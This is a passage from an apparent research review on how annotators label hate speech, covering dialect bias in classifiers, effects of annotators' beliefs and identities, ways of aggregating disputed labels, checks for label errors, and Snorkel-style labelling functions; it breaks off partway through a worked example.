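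The bias also carried over to other tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned English. Among people who reported their own race, the figures were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. The researchers call these gaps bias on the assumption that the average tweet is no more offensive in one dialect than in the other.

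*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that even if annotators labelled every example correctly, a classifier may learn and amplify a false link between dialect and abuse. This could happen if the dataset builders' search terms returned mostly abusive examples of a dialect, just as searching for "immigrant" can lead a classifier to associate that word with hate.

### Beliefs and politics

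In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied why annotators' labels differ. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for racism and offensiveness, without defining either. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing. The annotators then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs, including a standard scale measuring denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

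The table gives the correlations between annotators' beliefs and how racist they rated the posts. A positive number means that people who held the belief more strongly gave higher ratings.

| | Anti-Black posts | Posts in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | Not significant |
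| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.47 | Not significant |

The paper's best-known finding is that people with racist beliefs are less likely to find anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to find African American English toxic. The 2026 review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* repeats both parts of this finding, but the evidence for the first is much stronger. Based on squared correlations, racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation between annotators in their ratings of anti-Black posts, but less than 1% in their ratings of African American English.

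The annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. On average, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found those posts or in how offensive they found African American English. The researchers had expected white annotators to find African American English more offensive.

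A second study was closer to ordinary dataset building, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and about six ratings per post. Annotators with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, so politics had a clearer effect on ratings of the dialect than in the 15-post study. Some of these posts also contained swearing or slurs, which may be part of the reason.

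Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, found a political difference in another direction. They had 109 American crowd workers label tweets sent to public figures. The tweets came from a set of 140, including 50 that the researchers, one of them a legal expert, considered misogynistic hate speech. Each worker labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then another 15 using five types of hate speech plus "not hate speech".

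| | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with expert labels, two options | 70.3% | 57.5% | 62.6% |
| Match with expert labels, six options | 68.7% | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| Share marked as hate, two options | 28.9% | Not reported | 41.5% |
| Share marked as hate, six options | 45.4% | 62.1% | 68.1% |

Right-leaning workers marked more tweets as hate speech than left-leaning workers did, although the results on anti-Black posts might suggest the opposite. Conservatives in the 15-post study rated swearing as more offensive, and the right-leaning workers may have reacted the same way.

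Careless clicking is another possible explanation. Someone who clicked at random would mark half the tweets as hate when given two options and five sixths when given six. The right-leaning group's share also rose, from 41.5% to 68.1%. Workers who scored lower on conscientiousness marked more tweets as hate too. Agreement was very low (Krippendorff's alpha 0.15 with two options), and workers overall matched the experts about 64% of the time, roughly what someone would have got by marking nothing as hate. The researchers excluded nine people who failed attention checks, but these checks may not have caught every careless worker.

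Groups of annotators can label differently without having different values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which studies safety labels for AI output, distinguishes differences in values from misunderstandings of the task and ambiguous instructions. In the misogyny study, political leaning could be associated with any of the three.

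Interviews with nine other crowd workers suggest that pay also limits how much annotators express their own opinions. Several valued free speech and were reluctant to call anything hate speech, but most put the task instructions first because a requester can refuse to pay for work it dislikes. One said that "being subjective is a big no-no". Another would use a personal definition only if the instructions gave none. For this reason, detailed guidelines probably reduce the effect of annotators' beliefs, which is consistent with the high agreement that Röttger and colleagues got by using them.

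### Members of the targeted groups

Members of the group a post is about may notice a coded insult that others miss, or recognise a joke that others take for abuse. Goyal and colleagues tested this on 25,500 news comments. A third had been sampled for mentions of African Americans, a third for mentions of LGBTQ people and a third for neither. Five African American annotators, five LGBTQ annotators and five from neither group rated each comment.

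On average, LGBTQ annotators, African American annotators and a control group of annotators who were neither gave similar ratings. The control group's odds of calling a comment an identity attack were 0.91 times those of LGBTQ annotators and 0.94 times those of African American annotators. For example, if LGBTQ annotators saw an identity attack in 20% of comments, the control group would see one in about 18.5%. The control group's ratings of overall toxicity did not differ significantly from those of African American annotators.

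On about 12% of comments, the average rating from a specialised group differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The gaps went both ways, so they largely cancelled out in the overall averages. With only five people per group, some of these gaps would occur by chance, but 71% of the comments with a large gap mentioned an identity group, compared with about 50% of comments with no gap.

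For example, one commenter remarked sarcastically that a man had escaped being called a terrorist because his skin wasn't brown enough. All of the control annotators rated this comment toxic, but none of the African American annotators did. Another commenter pointed out that a news story didn't mention that a killer was black and the victims white. All of the African American annotators rated that comment toxic, but none of the control annotators did.

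*ModelCitizens* (2025) also reports significant differences between the toxicity ratings given by members of targeted groups and by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic. A dataset builder therefore can't correct outsiders' ratings by assuming that outsiders always underestimate harm.

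Gender has a weaker and less consistent effect. In the misogyny study, when annotators had two options, women marked 42.4% of tweets as hate and men 31.4%, but with six options the difference was not significant. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that annotators' gender had no significant effect on sexism labels, although their ethnicity and region did matter. Annotators from Africa had far lower odds of labelling a tweet sexist (an odds ratio of 0.06).

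Goyal and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each group's labels. On a set of test cases called HateCheck, the classifier trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels did best, with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control group and 0.71 for African American annotators. On ordinary news comments, it did worst of the three (0.87, against 0.90 and 0.91). The choice of annotators affected the classifier, but no group's labels were best on both tests, and the test labels also came from particular people.

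Recruiting members of a group may not be enough to bring their experience into the labels. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada to judge invented, ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had relevant personal experience, such as having migrated. These annotators found the posts more relevant to their own lives than the other annotators did, but did not rate them as more harmful.

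Before they began, some annotators in each half also talked to a chatbot about their experiences, and they could reread a short first-person summary as they worked. On average they rated the posts more harmful than the other annotators did (3.12 out of 5 versus 2.78), and they agreed with each other slightly less. The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately wrote posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently. Annotators may also have sensed what the researchers hoped to find, though one might then expect them to agree more.

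### Group averages and individual annotators

If demographic groups label differently, an annotator's age, gender or education should help predict that person's labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this with 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to random groups of the same sizes.

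Adding the demographic components did not significantly improve the model. For women, the basic model scored 62.2 on macro F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and counts both classes equally. The model with gender groups scored 62.3, and the model with random groups 62.4. The scores for men differed just as little.

This doesn't contradict the differences between groups. Treating everyone in a group as its average member is the ecological fallacy of the paper's title. The basic model had also seen at least some of each person's earlier labels, which already reflect any effect of that person's background. The study used a broad mix of toxic comments, so demographics might help more with posts about the annotator's own group. They might also help more with new annotators. Munir and colleagues cite later work from 2025 in which an annotator's past labels predicted new ones much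 better than demographics did.

The 641-person study shows how both findings can hold. On average, its Black annotators rated anti-Black posts 0.30 standard deviations more offensive than its white annotators did. If ratings in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white annotator about 58% of the time, so race is a weak predictor of one person's rating. But in a dataset with thousands of labels, individual differences average out and the group difference remains, so replacing one group of annotators with the other would shift many borderline labels in the same direction.

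In the sexism analysis, differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, leaving at most 8% for annotator demographics and everything else. Most tweets were fairly clearly sexist or not, whoever read them, but annotators' ethnicity and region still affected the odds of a tweet being labelled sexist.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, ask how much of the division over a post, if any, can be traced to annotator groups. They score polarisation from 0, when ratings form one cluster, to 1, when they form two separate, equally large clusters. For each comment, they searched for any group of at least three annotators whose ratings were not polarised. In two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, some comments had no such group, and the researchers call the remaining division "inherent". In two datasets with 70 or more annotators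 per item, every item had such a group.

Inherent polarisation is weak evidence against group effects. Five people who scatter across a five-point scale can look polarised by chance, and among 70 people it is nearly always possible to find three who agree. The researchers suspect that the small datasets have too few annotators to explain the division, and estimate that about 20 per item are enough.

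They then compared real demographic groups with random groups of the same size. Race and gender were each significantly linked to polarisation in three of the four datasets. Most of the scores were small, between −0.13 and 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. The largest, 0.53 for transgender annotators, was based on 31 annotations. The direction of the scores is hard to interpret because a positive score means that a group is unusually divided internally under the printed formula, but is explained in the text as disagreement with other groups. The results support a modest link between polarisation and both race and gender, but leave much of the disagreement unexplained.

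Members of a group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders overlooks the range of views within a community. A few annotators from a targeted group can notice things that outsiders miss, but their majority vote doesn't show what the whole community thinks.

Knowing annotators' beliefs would help more than knowing their demographics, at least for anti-Black posts. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recommend asking annotators a few short questions about their attitudes and publishing the answers with the data. Few dataset builders do this. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 33 include annotators' ages and 33 their gender, but only three include their political leanings.

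## What should be done when annotators disagree?

Suppose a post contains a coded insult about a minority, and a fifth of the available annotators belong to that minority. Each of them has a 0.9 probability of calling the post hateful, and everyone else has a 0.3 probability. If three randomly chosen annotators vote and the majority decides, the post is labelled hateful 38% of the time. If all three come from the targeted group, this rises to 97%.

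The first figure takes two steps. A randomly drawn annotator calls the post hateful with a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. At least two out of three such annotators do so with a probability of 3 × 0.42² × 0.58 + 0.42³ = 0.38. That average hides large differences between panels:

| Members of the targeted group on the panel | Chance of drawing such a panel | Chance that it labels the post hateful |
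|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 22% |
| 1 | 38% | 47% |
| 2 | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | 1% | 97% |

Adding annotators doesn't help, because a larger panel only reflects the annotator pool more closely. With 11 randomly chosen annotators, the chance of a "hateful" label falls to 29%.

Real gaps are usually narrower than this. The groups that Goyal and colleagues compared gave similar ratings on average, but they took opposite sides on some comments, as in the example. How the votes should be handled depends on whether the post has a correct label and, if it does, who is best placed to recognise it. Every common method implies some answer to these questions.

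### Reducing the votes to one label

Majority voting works well if each post has one correct label, each annotator is more likely than not to choose it, and annotators make their mistakes independently. Extra votes then cancel out individual mistakes. In the example, the second condition fails for one group whichever label is correct, because outsiders are right only 30% of the time if the post is hateful and members of the minority are right only 10% of the time if it isn't.

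Majority labels can also contradict each other, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements*. One set of annotators may find a phrase offensive while another set, labelling a different post with the same phrase, does not. In the example, two random panels would give the same post opposite labels 47% of the time. Such contradictions add noise to a classifier's training data even if every annotator applied a steady standard. Davani and colleagues also mention research on gang-related tweets, in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled differently from graduate students. Such annotators are rare on ordinary crowdwork platforms, so they would usually be outvoted.

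*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, goes further, arguing that majority voting typically imposes a Western, white and male view. That is plausible where such annotators dominate the pool and their labels differ a lot from those of other groups. The studies of race and gender in the previous section mostly found smaller and less consistent differences, so the damage is probably concentrated in a minority of posts.

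Some builders discard disputed posts instead. This makes sense if a split vote means that a post has no clear label and nobody needs a classifier to handle similar posts. In the example, three random annotators disagree 73% of the time, and the builders would then discard the post. When the three agree, they choose "not hateful" 72% of the time. A team that discards disputed posts therefore loses most of its coded insults and keeps some with the label "not hateful". If it also discards them from the test data, the classifier looks better than it is, because the remaining posts are easier.

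In adjudication, another person, usually an expert, decides how to label disputed posts. This assumes that the adjudicator knows the correct answer better than the original annotators do. That is reasonable when the dataset's builders have written detailed guidelines, because the adjudicator can check the post against a rule and record why one reading is right. When the guidelines lack detail, adjudication only replaces three people's opinions with one person's. In the example, the adjudicator would label the post hateful with a probability of 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the adjudicator's group.

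A majority vote also counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and weights the votes accordingly. It needs no posts with known answers:

1. Give every post a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. For each annotator, work out how often they say "hateful" when the provisional label is "hateful", and how often they say it when the provisional label is "not hateful".
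3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each post is hateful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If π is the share of posts that are hateful, A is the probability of seeing these votes on a hateful post, and B is the probability of seeing them on a harmless one, then

P(hateful) = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

Suppose half the posts are hateful, and three annotators make independent errors, with one right 90% of the time and the other two 55% of the time. The first calls a post hateful and the other two disagree. The probability of getting these labels is 0.90 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.182 if the post is hateful and 0.10 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.030 if it is not. The post therefore has an 86% probability of being hateful, because the first annotator is much more accurate than the other two.

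The method's weakness is that it measures reliability by agreement with the other annotators. In a hypothetical example, two outsiders and one member of the minority label 1,000 posts. All three mark 200 openly hateful posts, nobody marks 700 harmless ones, and the remaining 100 are coded insults like the one above. If the method starts from majority votes, it estimates that the member wrongly flags about 6% of harmless posts, compared with 0.3% for each outsider. When she is the only one to call a post hateful, it estimates a 4% chance that the post is hateful, although every such post is a coded insult. The final labels are the same as the majority's. With two members and one outsider, the outsider would look unreliable.

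Dawid and Skene's method therefore suits pools in which annotators differ mainly in care or skill. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that later versions such as GLAD also estimate how difficult each item is. These estimates could show that coded insults are hard to label, but the model would still estimate a single true label for each item.

### Scoring severity and strictness

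Ross and colleagues' German annotators roughly agreed on which tweets were worse, but differed on how bad a tweet had to be to count as hate speech. A method that measures a tweet's severity separately from each annotator's threshold could use such votes without calling anyone wrong. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) take this approach in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, and built the Measuring Hate Speech dataset.

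They replaced the single yes-or-no label with ten questions, each with ordered answers, and combined the answers into one score for each comment. The scale runs from supportive messages about a group, through neutral, biased, hostile and dehumanising ones, to calls for violence and finally genocide. The bus reply would probably fall near "bias", the mildest negative level.

The scores come from a Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams. It separates how able a candidate is from how hard the questions are and, in this version, from how strictly the examiner marks. For hate speech, the model is

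log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that an annotator chooses answer k to a question, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability that they choose the answer one step lower. The comment's position on the hate speech scale is θ, δ is how hard it is for any comment to score highly on that question, τₖ is how hard it is to get from answer k − 1 to answer k, and α is the annotator's strictness. A strict annotator, like a strict examiner, seldom gives high scores, and so is less likely to rate a comment as hateful.

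Suppose that θ − δ − τₖ is 0.5 for some comment and question. When choosing between the two neighbouring answers, an annotator with a strictness of 0 picks the higher one 62% of the time, and one with a strictness of 1.5 picks it 27% of the time. They will often disagree, but both sets of answers fit the same score for the comment. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that annotators don't need to agree, but each needs to be consistent, so that one number describes their strictness well.

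The researchers recruited 11,143 American crowd workers to label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each worker labelled six comments from a reference set and 20 others. The workers' batches of comments overlapped, which linked the workers into one network and let the researchers compare people who had mostly read different comments. The comment scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness, and the strictness estimates were equally reliable.

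These figures mean that the method places comments and annotators consistently, but like agreement figures they don't show that the scale is valid.

The model also lets annotators differ only in overall strictness. In the coded-insult example, the gap between 0.9 and 0.3 is about 3 units on the model's logarithmic scale. The model can fully explain this gap only if members of the minority are that much less strict about everything they label. If they are less strict only about insults to their own group, the model will estimate an average strictness that fits none of their answers well. The 641-person study found a pattern of this kind, with racist beliefs linked to lower ratings of anti-Black posts but not of posts in African American English.

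Kennedy and colleagues removed workers who seemed to give poor-quality answers, partly by checking how well each worker's answers fitted the model. This should catch people who click at random, but it could also remove someone who is sincerely strict about one target and lenient about another.

A classifier trained on the data took a comment's text and the annotator's strictness as input. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the Rasch scores, compared with 0.66 for Jigsaw's toxicity score. The comparison favours the new classifier because it was trained on this scale, while Jigsaw's was built to detect toxicity.

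### Keeping every annotator's view

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train a model on the share of votes each label received. If two out of three annotators call a post hateful, its label becomes 67% hateful and 33% not hateful. Researchers call this a soft label. It allows for posts on which people reasonably differ, but doesn't show why they differ.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on HateXplain, a widely used set of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that led to their choice. One type of classifier matched the majority label on 69.6% of test posts when trained on majority labels and on 68.7% when trained on soft labels. Training on soft labels brought its predictions much closer to the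 actual spread of votes, with a distance of 0.118 compared with 0.180 for majority labels, where 0 is a perfect match. The researchers also changed how they combined the highlighted words, so soft labels may not account for the whole improvement.

Three votes give only a rough estimate of how a population would divide. In the example, 42% of the pool would call the coded insult hateful, but the soft label from one panel can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Soft labels also don't record how each person voted, so a post that divides the targeted group from everyone else can get the same label as one that divides people at random.

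Davani and colleagues used the Gab Hate Corpus, which identifies who gave each label by an anonymous identifier. It has 27,665 posts, 18 annotators and at least three labels per post. Their main model has a shared part, which turns a post into a vector, and 18 small output layers, each trained on one annotator's labels. For a new post, the model predicts the label each of the 18 annotators would give, including those who labelled few similar posts. If a single answer is needed, it is the majority of the 18 predictions.

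Davani and colleagues tested this approach on hate speech and on six emotions in Reddit comments. It predicted the majority label as well as or better than a model trained only on majority labels. The spread of its predictions also tracked disagreement among annotators more closely than the usual measures of model uncertainty. A platform could use that spread to send divisive posts to a human moderator.

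If the 18 annotators are mostly outsiders, a majority of their predicted votes has the same problem as a majority of real ones. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person who deploys the classifier decide who votes by setting the make-up of a jury, for example 12 seats with six for members of the targeted group. The system fills each seat with a matching annotator from the dataset, predicts the jurors' decisions and averages them. It repeats this with different jurors and reports the median of the averages.

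In the example, a jury with six members of the minority and six outsiders would average 0.60, and the post would count as hateful. A jury with two members of the minority and ten outsiders, close to their shares in the pool, would average 0.40. The method doesn't determine who should be on the jury, but its advantage is that somebody has to choose the members and can be asked to defend the choice. With a majority vote, the make-up of the group depends on who signed up for the work.

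These methods need good predictions for the people whose views a majority vote would lose. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, 2026) tested this with 15 prediction algorithms on 46 English datasets, including the Gab Hate Corpus and Measuring Hate Speech. They measured how often each annotator's answers differed from those of other people who labelled the same texts, then compared this rate with the algorithms' errors on held-out labels.

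The algorithms predicted dissenters' labels less accurately. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025, where 1 is the largest possible error. On a five-point rating scale, that adds 0.4 to the mean squared error. The number of labels an annotator provided made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the algorithms favour people with popular opinions.

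Careless annotators may explain part of this result. Someone who clicks at random often disagrees with others and has unpredictable labels, and nothing in the study distinguishes such a person from a consistent dissenter. But if part of the effect comes from sincere dissenters, a predicted jury would represent the minority in the example less accurately than it represents everyone else.

A middle way is to model groups of like-minded annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes clustering annotators by how much they agree with each other. This pools the labels of people who share a view, without assuming that people of the same race or gender think alike.

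### Telling mistakes from honest disagreement

All the methods that keep dissenting votes also keep mistakes. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compares four of the automatic tools for finding mistakes on 17 datasets, one of which contains hate speech. One popular tool, confident learning, trains a model on part of the data and uses it to check the rest. If the model gives a post's recorded label a low probability, the tool treats that label as a likely error. Most studies delete the posts that such tools flag.

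Goswami and colleagues define a labelling error as any label that differs from the one true label. If a panel of minority members labelled the coded insult "hateful", the tool would probably flag that label, because most similar posts in the data would be labelled "not hateful". Unless a person checks the flagged posts, a tool like this can remove the same views that a majority vote does.

Checking labels by hand gives more useful results, but the figures are easy to misread. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues trained a classifier on HateXplain. It disagreed with the recorded label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection independently reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the 597 labels problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory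 language about a group, some labelled "hate speech" had no clear target, and the line between offensive and hateful was inconsistent.

The true share of errors in the test labels may be higher or lower than 17%. The reviewers did not look at the other 1,325 posts, and the classifier and the label may both be wrong on some of these because the classifier had learned from labels made in the same way. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the 335 may be fair judgements about an unclear boundary.

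When Eilertsen and colleagues removed the 335 posts, the classifier's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. It was bound to rise, because they removed only posts the classifier had got wrong. They describe agreement between HateXplain's annotators as strong, but Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.42. With agreement that low, three different annotators would have produced different labels for many posts without anyone making a mistake.

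A second check of HateXplain covered the posts whose labels were most likely to change. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with the 350 test tweets on which the original annotators had disagreed, 76 of which were still online. Three of the researchers relabelled these 76 using the UN definition of hate speech and, for each tweet, two other posts by the same user. They changed 37 of the labels.

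The researchers call this an error rate of 48.7%, but they had changed the definition and the available context as well as the annotators. The extra context can matter a great deal. For example, one tweet contains a reclaimed slur, and another post from the same account refers to "we as a black community", which the original annotators could not have known. Even with this context, the researchers' alpha was only 0.52, and they settled their differences by discussion. On posts like these, the new labels are better informed than the old ones, but another careful team could still label them differently.

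A German study, *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025), got closer to measuring real mistakes because it kept the guidelines the same. It used HOCON34k, a dataset of reader comments from newspaper websites. The annotators included professional moderators, and the guidelines define hate speech broadly enough to include insults and vulgar language. The researchers asked four people who had worked on the dataset to relabel 91 comments from its test set.

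Each of the four reviewers disagreed with the recorded label on between 16 and 26 of the 91 comments, but all four agreed that the label was wrong on only five. A single reviewer would have put the error rate at between 18% and 29%, compared with 5.5% when all four had to agree. Much of the difference comes from comments that were hard to judge on their own. The reviewers marked 18, 21, 42 and 45 comments as lacking enough context, so they also disagreed about which comments were unclear.

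Weber and colleagues estimated from this sample of 91 comments that between 78 and 96 of the 1,592 test comments were mislabelled. That range is too narrow because it is just the central estimate plus or minus 10%. If the sample was random, a standard 90% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%, or roughly 35 to 180 comments.

They then had three annotators review 313 test-set comments on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had disagreed with the recorded label. The annotators changed 201 of the labels. All three agreed on 107 of these changes, or 6.7% of the test set, which is close to the 5.5% from the small sample. The other 94 changes came from votes of two to one. A split vote among three new annotators is no better evidence than one among three old ones, so it is doubtful whether those 94 changes are corrections. All 201 changes moved the labels towards GPT-4o's answers,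 and its scores improved more than those of the other systems, a bias the researchers warn of.

Unanimity among reviewers is a sensible test for mistakes in prescriptive annotation. It proves little in descriptive annotation, because five people can honestly hold a view that a sixth does not, so the dataset builder needs other evidence about where the disagreement comes from.

Chew and colleagues use a framework from survey research and psychology to analyse disagreement. They first assume each item has one true label and divide the errors into three parts. An item may be hard for everyone, as the bus reply is without the news story. An annotator may have a lasting tendency, such as missing sarcasm. The same annotator may also label differently from day to day because of tiredness or distraction. For subjective tasks, they add a fourth part, each annotator's own stable interpretation of the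 item. Under this fourth part, someone who has thought about the bus reply and sincerely considers it a complaint about a bus company has made no error.

To tell which parts matter, Chew and colleagues used data from a different task, in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs and explained their choices. Two months later, without knowing who had written what, they judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense. An annotator who rejects their own earlier label has probably made a mistake. In the fitted model, the chance of this is about 7% for a typical annotator, though the four differed considerably.

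The second round also shows who accepts whose reasoning. If these verdicts vary mostly by item, annotators are struggling with the same difficult cases, and it is reasonable to look for one correct label. If they vary mostly because of lasting differences between annotators, and because particular pairs accept or reject each other's reasoning, several consistent interpretations probably exist.

| Source of variation in the verdicts | Variance |
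|---|---|
| How strict the judge was | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual interpretations better than one shared truth, but their results look more like a mixture of hard items and personal differences. By their own criteria, the variance for labellers and pairs should be much larger than the variance for items, but both are smaller. The judges are the largest source of variance, perhaps because some people are harder to convince than others. The results also come from only four people and a task that has little in common with hate speech.

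The procedure would still be useful for hate speech datasets, which seldom contain repeated labels. Builders could show annotators some of their earlier labels a few weeks later, along with colleagues' labels and explanations. The builders can then correct any labels that annotators withdraw. If annotators stand by a label that breaks the written guidelines, the builders can correct it or rewrite an unclear rule. If annotators stand by a label that the guidelines allow, the builders have good reason to keep the disagreement in the data.

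Dataset users can choose how to handle disagreement only if the dataset includes every annotator's vote with an anonymous identifier. They can then calculate a majority label, a soft label or the verdict of a particular jury.

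## How do labelling functions work?

Hand annotation requires paying people to read every post, and most of those posts will not be hateful. Weak supervision avoids much of this cost by training a classifier on noisy labels from rules, sources or other models. Its main tool is the labelling function, a short program that gives a post a label or abstains. A team can write ten labelling functions in a few days and run them on millions of posts. The functions' labels will conflict, as annotators' labels do, so the team still needs a way to combine them.

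### Four kinds of labelling function

Formally, a labelling function is

λ: X → Y ∪ {∅}

where X is the set of posts, Y is the set of labels (here "hateful" and "not hateful") and ∅ means that the function abstains. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, use this definition in a system they built at Stanford for creating training data without labelling it by hand. They set no limits on what happens inside the function, so it can be a keyword search, a database lookup or even the answers of one crowd worker.

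The option to abstain is important for hate speech because a slur is some evidence of hate, but the absence of slurs is very weak evidence that a post is harmless. A function that returned "not hateful" for every post without a slur would mislabel the bus reply and every other coded insult.

A lexicon match labels a post "hateful" if it contains a word from a list, and otherwise abstains. Word lists can also be used more directly in training, as in *DeL-haTE* (2020), which sets bounds for each class using words that count for or against hate speech and offensive language, and penalises a classifier that breaks them.

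A source rule labels a post based on where it appeared, regardless of its text. For example, it might return "hateful" for every post on a white supremacist forum.

Existing classifiers can also serve as labelling functions, even if they were trained for a different task or on a different dataset. The function returns a label only when the classifier's confidence passes a threshold. A high threshold makes the function more accurate but reduces its coverage, the share of posts it labels. In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) choose each threshold by weighing precision against coverage, with more weight on precision. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) automates the search for classifiers by using a language model to write code that finds ready-made toxicity models in a public library.

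Language models can also write the rules. The user describes the task and the labels, and the model returns a short program. The program then runs on any number of posts with very little compute, and a person can read and correct it.

### Combining the votes without true labels

Snorkel runs every labelling function on every post and stores the results in a matrix, Λ, with one row per post and one column per function. For three invented functions, part of it might look like this:

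| Post | Slur list | Source rule | Toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames immigrant drivers for late buses | Abstains | Abstains | Not hateful |
| Repeats a slur to report abuse | Hateful | Abstains | Abstains |
| Uses slurs on an extremist forum | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |

A label model turns each row into one probable label. To do this well, it needs an estimate of how accurate each function is. There are no true labels to check against, so Snorkel estimates accuracy from the pattern of agreements and conflicts between the functions.

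It is surprising that this works, but a small example shows how it can. Suppose three functions vote on every post and make independent errors, each with the same accuracy on hateful and harmless posts. Functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of posts, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Two functions agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, they agree at a rate of a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and doubling this rate and subtracting 1 gives (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1). The three pairs therefore give three equations:

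(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = 0.48

(2a₁ − 1)(2a₃ − 1) = 0.32

(2a₂ − 1)(2a₃ − 1) = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for a₂ and 0.7 for a₃. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates, so the calculation only works if the functions are right more often than wrong. Two functions would not be enough, because they give one equation with two unknowns.

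Snorkel handles the general case, in which functions abstain and some of them overlap, with a probability model of the votes and the true labels together:

p(Λ, Y) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ w · φᵢ(Λ, yᵢ))

For post i, φᵢ records whether each function voted, whether its vote matches the true label yᵢ, and whether certain pairs of functions gave the same answer. The weights w measure how much each of these matters, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Y is unknown, Snorkel sums the probabilities over all possible true labels and searches for the weights that make the observed votes most likely. It then uses these weights to calculate the probability that each post is hateful. Dawid and Skene's method for annotators uses the same idea.

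The label model isn't always worth the effort. Ratner and colleagues show that it helps most when posts receive a moderate number of votes. With very few votes there are few conflicts to settle, and with a great many a simple majority is usually right. On five of their tasks, the label model improved label accuracy over majority vote by between 0.1 and 7.0 percentage points. On three text datasets, Lam and colleagues found that Snorkel's labels scored clearly higher than majority vote on one (0.638 against 0.595) and very slightly lower on the other two.

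### One post worked by hand

Majority vote does much worse when hateful posts are rare and the functions can only vote "hateful" or abstain. Suppose 5% of the posts in a collection are hateful, far more than on ordinary social media. A slur list flags 60% of the hateful posts and 20% of the others, since people also quote and reclaim slurs. A source rule flags 30% of the hateful posts and 3% of the others.

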